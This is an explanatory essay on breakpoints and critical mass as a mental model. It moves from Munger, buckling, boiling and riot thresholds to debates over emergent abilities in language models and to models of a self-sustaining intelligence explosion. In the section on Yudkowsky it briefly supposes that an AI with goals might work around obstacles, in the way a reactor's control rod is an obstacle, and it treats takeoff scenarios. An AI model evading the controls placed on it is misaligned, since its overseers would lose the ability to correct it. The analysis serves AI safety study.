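# Breakpoints and Criticality: A Mental Model of Sudden Change and Its Use in Arguments About AI

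## What is the breakpoint model, and where does it come from?

A breakpoint is a value of some input at which a system's behaviour changes abruptly. For example, a thin upright rod changes little as weights are piled on it, until at one particular weight it bows sideways and gives way. The related term "critical mass" comes from nuclear physics, where it means the smallest amount of fissile material that sustains a chain reaction. People now use it for the smallest amount of anything that keeps a process going. Criticality is the state of a system exactly at such a threshold.

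The investor Charlie Munger (1924–2023), Warren Buffett's partner at the holding company Berkshire Hathaway, recommended breakpoints and critical mass as general tools of thought, and the website Farnam Street introduced them to a much wider readership. People also apply these ideas to artificial intelligence. Some argue that abilities appear suddenly once a model is big enough, or that AI progress could reach a point where it sustains itself, and several companies have written thresholds of ability into their safety policies. Whether any of these is a real breakpoint depends on what a breakpoint is, and Munger offered little help in defining the term.

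### Munger's remarks

In April 1994, Munger told an investment class at the University of Southern California that picking stocks was one small part of "worldly wisdom", which required 80 or 90 models from many disciplines. The most reliable models, he said, came from hard science and engineering. In *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, the book that collects his talks, Munger gives breakpoints one sentence: "The engineering idea of breakpoints, that's a very powerful model too." He gives critical mass one sentence with the same praise before turning to cost-benefit analysis.

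Munger describes the model more fully in a second remark, quoted in Farnam Street's *Charlie Munger*. When several forces push in the same direction, he says, often "you don't get simple addition". The result is something like a nuclear explosion, where there is not much worth seeing until the mass is large enough. Sometimes the forces just add up, and sometimes they combine "on a break-point or critical-mass basis". The article doesn't date the remark and quotes the 1994 talk shortly before it, so a reader could easily think both come from the same speech. The remark is probably later, because Morningstar's *Charlie Munger* places the explosion comparison in the newsletter *Outstanding Investor Digest* in 1997. In December of that year, the newsletter began printing a talk that Munger had given at Stanford in 1996.

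Munger goes on to say that "more commonly" the forces conflict, and the result is "huge, miserable trade-offs". So by his own account, the breakpoint is not the usual case.

Munger (2003) returned to the subject nine years after the first talk, in *Academic Economics*, a lecture at the University of California at Santa Barbara. He lists four likely causes of extreme success. One is adding factors together, often with non-linear results, and here he brings in breakpoints and critical mass: "You get a little bit more mass, and you get a lollapalooza result." (Lollapalooza was his word for an outsized effect from causes that reinforce each other.) Of the three passages, this comes closest to a definition, but it isn't one, because Munger says that output can jump without saying in which systems it does or how to recognise the breakpoint beforehand. In the same lecture he criticises economists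 for "physics envy", the craving for formulas as exact as those of physics, so he may well have thought a precise definition unnecessary.

His vague remarks mix up two different ideas. One is that more of a single thing can cause a jump, and the other is that several different things together can do what none of them does alone. 25iq's *What does Charlie Munger mean* (2015), a blog post built around his sayings, quotes an example of the second: medicine brought tuberculosis under control only by giving each patient three different drugs.

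Suppose, for example, that one bacillus in a million resists any given drug, that resistance to one drug has no bearing on resistance to another, and that a patient carries a hundred million bacilli. One drug then leaves about a hundred survivors, which multiply and bring the disease back. Two drugs together leave a survivor in about one patient in ten thousand, and three in about one patient in ten billion. Each drug divides the expected number of survivors by a million, but the outcome switches from relapse to cure once that number falls far below one. Since a patient can't carry a fraction of a bacillus, most patients then have none left. With these numbers, adding a second drug is enough to cure almost all patients, and the third protects those who arrive with a strain that already resists one of the others.

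### How the idea spread

Farnam Street's *Critical Mass and Tipping Points* defines critical mass, which Munger left undefined, as the point at which something is "prevalent enough to grow, or sustain, a process, reaction, or technology". The essay also gives "boiling point", "percolation threshold" and "tipping point" as other names for critical mass, but these terms describe things that have little in common beyond an abrupt change. Boiling doesn't sustain itself, since a pan of water stops boiling when the cook turns off the gas. The percolation threshold is about connection. If the squares of a very large grid are filled at random, an unbroken path of neighbouring filled squares first runs from one side to the other when about 59% of them are full, but no filled square makes another more likely to fill.

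The essay then turns to viral videos, urban legends, revolutions and having enough savings to quit one's job. Its subtitle says it will show readers how to identify inflection points before they happen, but on revolutions it says that "it is almost impossible to predict when that change will occur". It says the few students who began the Beijing protests of 1989 "were the critical mass", but it applies the label in hindsight, after demonstrations had followed in more than 300 towns. Used this way, the term adds nothing to the statement that the protests spread.

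One example in the essay is better because it has the form of a proper breakpoint claim, with a stated input, output and number. Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute found by computational analysis that an idea makes no visible progress while fewer than 10% of a population hold it unshakeably, and that it spreads fast above that share. The population was simulated, however, and Farnam Street remarks that the true percentage is probably much lower but does not give a figure.

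Critical mass is still a standard mental model. Farnam Street's *The Great Mental Models Volume 3*, a book on systems and mathematics, offers its chapter on critical mass as the free sample. Farnam Street's *Mental Models*, the site's list of about 100 models, quotes Munger as saying that taking in the big ideas of all the disciplines is "not that hard to do". Developer Tea's *Mental Models*, a podcast episode for programmers, credits Farnam Street's list and calls the idea "criticality", which seems to have been an entry there at the time. The episode concludes that the last step before a change of phase is worth more than the steps before it, but heating water in a kettle is a counterexample (see below).

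Others have confused the breakpoint with a different concept. GuruFocus' *Charlie Munger*, an article for investors, explains a "break point" as "an intentional small pause" for safety, reflection and debugging, and advises readers to put a few in their investment checklists. Programmers do use the word that way, for a line of code where a program halts so that someone can inspect it. Munger clearly meant something else, since he mentioned breakpoints together with critical mass, but the mistake is understandable because he never defined the word. Even the *Almanack* is inconsistent about which field the idea belongs to. Munger calls it an engineering idea, while an introductory chapter by another writer lists it under physics and chemistry.

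Robert Hagstrom's *A Latticework of Mental Models*, a book chapter on Munger's method, sets a stricter standard. Following the computer scientist John Holland, Hagstrom describes the method as taking a model from a field where people understand it and applying it to a field they hope to understand better. He sees no benefit in doing this without knowing how the model works. He also cites the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who concluded in 1901 that learning carries over from one situation to another only where the two have similar elements. By that standard, people should know how a few real breakpoints work before looking for them in new places.

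### Buckling

Stand a straight steel rod on end, with a pivot at the top and another at the bottom, and press down on it. The mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out in the eighteenth century the load at which it buckles:

critical load = π²EI/(KL)²

Here E is the stiffness of the material, about 200 billion pascals for steel. I measures how widely the cross-section spreads around its centre; for a solid round rod it is π/64 times the fourth power of the diameter. L is the length, and K depends on how the ends are held; it is 1 if both can pivot and one half if both are rigidly clamped.

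A small sideways nudge shows why the threshold is sharp. Once the rod bows slightly, the load acts off-centre and bends it further, in proportion to the bow. The rod's stiffness resists, also in proportion to the bow. The size of the bow therefore cancels out, and the load alone determines which effect is greater. Below the critical load the rod springs straight again, while above it even the smallest bow grows. In symbols, the balance is EI·y″ = −P·y, where P is the load and y is the sideways displacement at each height. The gentlest curve that fits between two pivots is half a sine wave, and it satisfies the equation only when P = π²EI/L².

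For a rod 1 metre long and 10 millimetres thick, this comes to about 970 newtons, the weight of a heavy man. A rod half as long can carry four times as much, about 3,900 newtons. Ordinary structural steel of that thickness would not start to crush until about 20,000 newtons, so the straight shape fails at a much lower load than the material does. Beyond the critical load, a small increase produces a large bend. At just 1% above critical, the theory for a perfectly springy rod gives a bow of about 9 centimetres, by which point ordinary steel has bent permanently.

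The control variable is the input that someone raises step by step, here the load. The response variable is the output that may or may not jump, here the bow.

No real rod is perfectly straight, and a load magnifies any slight initial bow by a factor of 1/(1 − load/critical load). A bow of 1 millimetre becomes 2 millimetres at half the critical load, 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%. The sharp corner in the ideal curve becomes a steep bend, so anyone who measures the bow gets warning as the load nears the critical value. In 1932 the engineer Richard Southwell showed how to calculate the critical load from measurements taken well short of it. When the added bow divided by the load is plotted against the added bow, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is 1/(critical load).

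Prediction works here because the response variable moves before the jump and theory gives the shape of the curve. With an alarm that distinguishes only "standing" from "collapsed" instead of a ruler, the same rod would collapse without warning.

### Boiling

Developer Tea's example of criticality is a lake in winter. The water cools from five degrees to four to three and stays liquid, until "that last degree changed the phase of the water". People tell the same story about kettles, and it is wrong in both cases.

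Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, and going from 99 to 100 °C takes practically the same amount as going from 50 to 51 °C. Once the water reaches 100 °C, turning all of it to steam takes about 2,260 kilojoules more, roughly 540 times the heat needed to warm it by one degree, and the temperature stays at 100 °C throughout. A 2-kilowatt kettle that lost no heat would bring a kilogram of water from 20 °C to the boil in just under three minutes, then need another 19 minutes to boil dry.

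Freezing is similar. A kilogram of water already at 0 °C has to lose about 334 kilojoules before it is all ice, roughly as much as it loses in cooling from 80 °C to 0 °C. This is one reason lake ice thickens over weeks. Physicists call this energy latent heat. Cutrell, the podcast's host, correctly defines it as "the energy needed to complete a phase change" in *Activation energy*, a note on a related model. Cooling water by the last degree to 0 °C is therefore not enough to freeze it.

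Whether boiling is abrupt depends on the control variable. The response variable, the share of the water that has turned to steam, jumps from 0 to 100% at 100 °C when plotted against temperature, but rises in a straight line for the whole 19 minutes when plotted against the heat added. Any claim that a system has a breakpoint therefore needs to specify which variable changes abruptly, and against which other variable.

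The question also clarifies the podcast's other examples, a student one course short of a degree and a programmer who finishes a feature but forgets to upload it. The student's knowledge rises gradually with each course, but the right to put a degree on a CV comes all at once with the last one, because the university chose how many courses to require and could have required one fewer.

### Crowds

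Most of Farnam Street's examples concern people rather than matter, and its history of how the idea came to be applied to people is muddled. The essay says that a collaboration between the game theorist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter led to the identification of critical mass in 1971. In fact, Schelling published "Dynamic Models of Segregation" in 1971, and Granovetter separately published "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior", which built on it, in 1978. The essay also credits the political scientist Morton Grodzins with the first sociological use in the 1960s, which seems to conflict with the first claim. That date is also too late, since Grodzins was writing about a "tip point" in white flight from city neighbourhoods in 1957. Nuclear physicists used the term "critical mass" before any of them, and Alan Turing had compared a mind to an atomic pile by 1950.

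Granovetter's model behaves very differently from the rod. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he or she joins in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one rioter.

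The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51. Yet, as Granovetter pointed out, a newspaper reporter would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker break a window.

The control variable here is the distribution of thresholds. It isn't the size of the crowd, which was 100 both times, and it is hardly the average willingness to riot. In this example, one gap near the bottom of the distribution determines whether the riot spreads. Munger's "little bit more mass" would be a poor guide, because adding a thousand people with thresholds of 2 or more to the second crowd would still leave one rioter, while adding one person with a threshold of 1 would lead everybody to riot.

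Granovetter also worked through a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve, which is less contrived than a row of thresholds from 0 to 99. He kept the average at 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around that average. At a standard deviation of 10 the riot stalls at about one person, at 12 it stalls at about four, and at 12.2 at about six. Just beyond that, nearly all 100 join. This is a breakpoint, with the spread of thresholds as control variable and the number of rioters as response variable. But the spread is harder to measure than the load on a rod. An engineer can read the load off a dial and use Southwell's line to work out how much more the rod will bear. A police officer who counts four rioters has no measurement of the spread to plot that number against, because the spread depends on what a hundred people would do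 in situations that have not yet arisen.

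## Do AI abilities appear suddenly at a critical size?

Language models are easier to study than crowds because their developers choose their size, know how much text they train on and can test them as often as they like. The claim that some abilities appear suddenly at a critical size therefore has the form of a proper breakpoint claim, with size as the control variable and a test score as the response variable. Researchers have argued about this claim since 2022, and much of the argument is about whether those are the right variables.

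### Why the average error falls smoothly

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, 10% gives 2.3, and certainty gives 0. The pretraining loss is the average of these errors. At a loss of 2.2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 11%.

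As models grow, the loss falls along a predictable curve:

loss = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. L∞ is the loss that no increase in size would remove, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would cut the removable part of the loss by about a fifth, as long as the model had enough text to train on.

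The loss curve is smooth because the loss is an average over many different tokens. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives those tokens jumps from 10% to nearly 100%. Its loss falls by 0.0000023, too little to notice. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. Thousands of small jumps at different times would add up to a smooth slope, so a smooth loss curve is no evidence against jumps in particular abilities.

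### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it, and they borrowed the term "phase transition" from physics to describe this pattern.

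One of their examples is a set of arithmetic problems, mainly adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored under 1% at every size below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. OpenAI had trained no GPT-3 model between the last two sizes, so there are no measurements of how the score rose from 8% to 80%.

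Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that a harmful ability could appear the way arithmetic did, absent from every small model a developer had tested and present in the next large one. They also warned that a finished model may have abilities nobody knows about because nobody has given it the right prompt. That is a different problem, because people can suddenly discover an ability that developed slowly.

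Even in 2022, there was evidence that the critical size varied between models. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to do arithmetic at sizes that differ by a factor of five. On about half the subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, scores jumped at 280 billion parameters for DeepMind's Gopher but at 70 billion for its successor Chinchilla, which was trained on more text. Wei and colleagues themselves wrote that the scale at which an ability emerges is not "an immutable property of the ability" and that better data might lower it.

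### The scoring objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, its chance of credit is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
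|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds 11 percentage points to the all-or-nothing score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds about 80. At 50%, a test of a hundred questions would usually record no correct answers, so the model would seem to lack the ability completely. The average number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls linearly as per-token accuracy rises. The all-or-nothing score misses this gradual improvement because it counts only fully correct answers, like the alarm that registers only whether the rod has collapsed.

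Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers. When they kept the exact score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. They also created a jump on purpose, using simple image-copying networks whose error fell smoothly with size. When they counted an image as copied only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

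The same reasoning makes GPT-3's improvement in addition look less dramatic. If each answer had four independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of 32%, 53% and 95%. That is still a fast improvement, but it is spread over a roughly thirtyfold increase in size. Independence is only an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

The objection shows that a sudden jump in a score doesn't prove that the model itself changed suddenly. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further, reporting Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper doesn't support that, and its limitations section says it isn't claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

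Complete success is often what matters, since a program with one wrong character may not run. A smooth partial score helps with prediction only if it tracks complete success, and the number of wrong tokens can be a poor guide. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of adding 10 and 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is off by one and 11 is off by ten. On a task of unscrambling words, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the wrong-token count improved at first and then levelled off, and that it correlated poorly with exact success. Wei and colleagues had a similar problem with six tasks in 2022. The models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores were still flat, but this couldn't be used to predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise sharply.

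### A threshold in the loss

Some thresholds also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their test results against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did equally well whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two exams and two sets of maths problems), every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

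Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, improved before the threshold. But until the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a 25% probability. The early improvement gave a false impression of progress, because the models had only stopped favouring wrong answers.

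Scores rose gradually once loss fell below the threshold of 2.2, so the curve bends there but doesn't jump. A model just past the threshold is barely better than guessing, which leaves some time to notice the change.

This result also explains why critical sizes vary so much. If η is the loss at which an ability starts to appear, the scaling formula gives the size at which a model reaches it:

critical size = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

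But this holds only for a fixed amount of training text, because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more text. Du and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter models scored no better than chance on the four hard tests when trained on at most 500 billion tokens, but one trained on 3 trillion passed the threshold. As with boiling water, whether and where a jump appears depends on what is plotted on the horizontal axis. The figure of 2.2 isn't universal either, because losses can't be compared across different texts or across different ways of cutting the same text into tokens.

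### Models of the same size

Almost all of these studies trained one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order in which it sees its data. In one experiment, 200 small models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

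As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models grew gradually. Suppose models of five increasing sizes succeed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 27% chance of seeing its first success at the second size, 32% at the third and 22% at the fourth. Several laboratories could therefore each report a different sharp critical size.

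Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold, a minimum model size, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded. On the addition task, success became possible quite suddenly when models went from two layers of computation to three. On a simpler counting task, models with a single layer never handled longer sequences, however wide the layer was.

The split remained when the researchers used continuous measures of error, so it isn't a product of scoring. It also appeared in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The researchers reset its last attention layer and its output layer at random in 80 different ways, then continued training each copy on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. With 5% exam questions, nearly all copies scored close to zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero while others reached 25% or more, and a model three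 times larger succeeded every time. With over 20%, all copies did about as well as guessing or better. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, so most of this success consisted of learning to answer in the right format, which makes it weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task tested copying by showing the model a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply.

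Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the step varied widely between seeds. In an example run, the probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. These copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so "abrupt" here means within about 1% of the run.

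The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, which give each earlier token a weight that determines how much the model draws on it. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied, and the model needed both heads.

To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy without the ability and the first one with it. They ran the same prompt through both, then replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier copy with those from the later copy, changing nothing else. They repeated this for each head and picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the right answer. Replacing the attention weights of all 16 at once recovered most of the difference between the two copies. The earlier model could already use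 the information once its attention was directed to the right place, so the test made the ability appear one saved copy earlier. The test can't be used to predict the ability, because it requires weights from a model that already has it.

An artificial task suggests why such learning is sudden. The model is given 16 random bits, and each output bit indicates whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. A model that attends to only two of the three can predict the output no better than chance, so its loss on that bit doesn't fall until it attends to all three. During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model found another set of bits. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right bits, the plateaus disappeared and it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

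A jump can therefore be real within a single training run even though there is no fixed critical size. A larger model is more likely to learn the pattern and tends to learn it sooner, but two models of the same size can end up as different as Granovetter's two crowds. The same model also learned to copy different strings at different times, so even copying isn't quite one ability with one jump, and a score averaged over many strings would rise more gradually.

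### Predicting an ability before it appears

Southwell could predict when a rod would buckle because it bends a little beforehand. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a similar early sign in 30 small two-layer models that learned to continue repeated sequences in an artificial language. An attention head that attends to the previous token formed first, and the ability followed a median of 975 steps later, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn just as well, but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on two new set-ups. The ability arrived within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of the first and 9 of 10 runs of the second.

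The rule has limits. Howe set up ten runs in which the ability could never develop, using a language where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all ten. Requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour as well removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the interval between the sign and the ability. The ability always appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the seeds differed less than in the Pythia copying task. Most importantly, Howe already knew which mechanism to watch, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that would worry a developer.

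Another approach is to give smaller models extra training on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Charlie Snell and others, in which this made some abilities appear in smaller models than usual. In some cases, the researchers could then predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the hope that researchers will find the loss at which whole classes of abilities, such as strategic planning, tend to appear. But Du and colleagues could locate their threshold only because some of their models had crossed it, so a threshold of that kind helps later developers more than the first one to reach it.

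The experiments on seeds and attention used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, and tasks that are trivial for those models. The main lesson that carries over to frontier models is that training one model per size can't establish a critical size. Training ten copies of a frontier model to see how much they differ would be very expensive, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. An ability such as breaking into a computer network draws on many skills. If each skill helps a little on its own, jumps in individual skills at different times would average out into a gradual rise, but if the task fails unless every skill is present, success could come as suddenly as in the ten-token example. Much of a frontier model's ability also comes from training after pretraining,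 which the pretraining loss doesn't measure.

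## Can AI progress reach a point where it sustains itself?

AI developers now use their models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, so each model helps to build the next. Some people expect this loop to pass a threshold beyond which progress sustains itself, and they often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. The comparison is much older than Munger's remarks on critical mass. Turing (1950) used it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to answer the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. A neutron entering an atomic pile (the early name for a reactor) causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below critical size and grows if it is above. Turing thought most human minds were below critical size, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds turn one idea into a whole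 theory. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" but offered no argument that it could, and he called his comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". But a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't guarantee an explosion. The second machine might be only slightly better than the first, and the third might improve on the second by even less.

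### The first reactor

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A uranium atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, but many of them escape or hit something that absorbs them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a training handbook, gives the example of a source that adds 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor with k = 0.6. The first 100 lead to 60 more, those 60 lead to 36, and so on. With the source still running, the total settles at 250. In general, the reactor multiplies the source by

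1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The sum is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 1 it has no limit, and above 1 the neutrons multiply even without a source. The same formula applies to the slightly bent rod, with k in place of load divided by critical load, and it gives the same kind of warning before the threshold.

Enrico Fermi's team relied on this warning in Chicago in the autumn of 1942, as they built a pile of graphite and uranium layer by layer. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the neutron intensity at the centre for each height. The intensity rose partly because the pile was growing, and this part of the increase was proportional to the square of the pile's radius. Fermi therefore divided the square of the radius by the intensity, which gave him a number that would fall to zero at the critical size.

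| Layers built | Neutron intensity | Radius squared ÷ intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi placed the threshold. Calculations made before construction had been less accurate. According to the United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi knew from theory what to plot, but he needed measurements from below the threshold to locate it.

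On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, a physicist pulled out the last control rod in steps. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes how the neutron count rose after each step and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. After the final step, Fermi said the count would keep rising, and it did for 28 minutes, until he had the reaction stopped.

With every rod out, k was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. It grew this slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are delayed. They come from fragments of the split atoms, seconds or even a minute later. This small share raises the average generation time, the time the chain takes to go round once, from about a thousandth of a second in a graphite pile to almost a tenth. Near the threshold, the growth rate is roughly

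(k − 1) / generation time

so the sign of k − 1 determines whether the reaction grows, and the generation time has a large effect on how fast. Without the delay, the same pile would have doubled about every second. The delay gives protection only up to a k of about 1.0065, because above that the prompt neutrons, those released at once, can sustain the reaction by themselves. Engineers call this condition prompt critical, and nuclear weapons depend on it.

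### Three scenarios for AI

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) used the nuclear pile to set out the possibilities for an AI that improves itself. He treated k loosely as the return on reinvestment, or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose gains grow only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work would yield a gain of 13.8, and reinvesting that gain would add only about 0.00001 more. If k is just above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, as one contributor among many. If k is far above 1 even without relying on slow steps such as building chip factories, the AI is "prompt critical" and may improve enormously before anyone can respond.

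Yudkowsky says in a footnote that "no argument by analogy is intended", and he notes that uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out, whereas an AI with goals might work around an obstacle. He gives the pile's doubling time as two minutes, which seems to be the time Fermi recorded for growth by a factor of about 2.7. He also says that without delayed neutrons the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, which fits a water-cooled reactor better than a graphite one. Neither number affects his main point that Fermi could raise k safely because he understood neutrons and uranium, and that nobody understands AI that well.

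The second scenario is roughly the view of the economist Robin Hanson, although Yudkowsky notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. On this view, a single AI is small compared with a world economy of billions of people, so most progress in AI will continue to come from outside that AI. The world economy could still grow very fast, doubling in between a month and a year.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it, and that one will already have sped up progress. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

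Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect k to rise gradually, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. k in Fermi's pile also rose gradually, and the pile still behaved differently above 1. A gradual rise gives people time to intervene just above the threshold, while growth is still slow. They have less time if k keeps rising quickly.

### What the growth models say

Recent models mostly replace k with an equation for a measure of AI capability, A:

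rate of increase of A = c × A^r

Here c is a constant. If r = 1, A doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, then take 10 years at r = 1, about 20 years at r = 0.8 and just under 6 at r = 1.2. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years, at which point the curve has a vertical asymptote, also called a singularity. Researchers who use such models generally expect the equation to stop describing reality before then.

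Being below this threshold has a milder effect than it does in the pile. A chain reaction with k below 1 dies out without a source, but progress with r between 0 and 1 continues indefinitely, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, explains where r comes from. He starts with an economic model in which the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β). L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If AI does the research and A measures its efficiency, the amount of labour is computing power multiplied by A. With computing power held constant, the two powers of A combine:

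r = 1 + λ − β

Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if the benefit of extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Other papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but their values aren't comparable. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, Ord's r is 1.2 and the ratio is 3. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assumed that the ratio would start between 0.4 and 3.6. That range includes values on both sides of 1, so the model can't be used to predict which side of the threshold AI research would start on.

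A common objection is that research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a project spends 80% of its time on thinking and programming and 20% waiting for training runs. Even infinitely fast AI researchers would make the project only five times faster. The usual reply is that better researchers would choose more informative experiments and learn to run them on less computing power. That would help less if the important experiments have to be as large as the newest models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They found that labour could largely replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in the version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

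### How long the loop takes

The equation above treats progress as continuous, but a new model can't help with research until somebody has trained it. Ord shows that this delay makes a large difference. Suppose A starts at 1 and its rate of increase is A². If progress is continuous, A reaches infinity at time 1. If each generation takes one unit of time and the improvement arrives only at the end, A is 2 at time 1, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A still grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite at every step.

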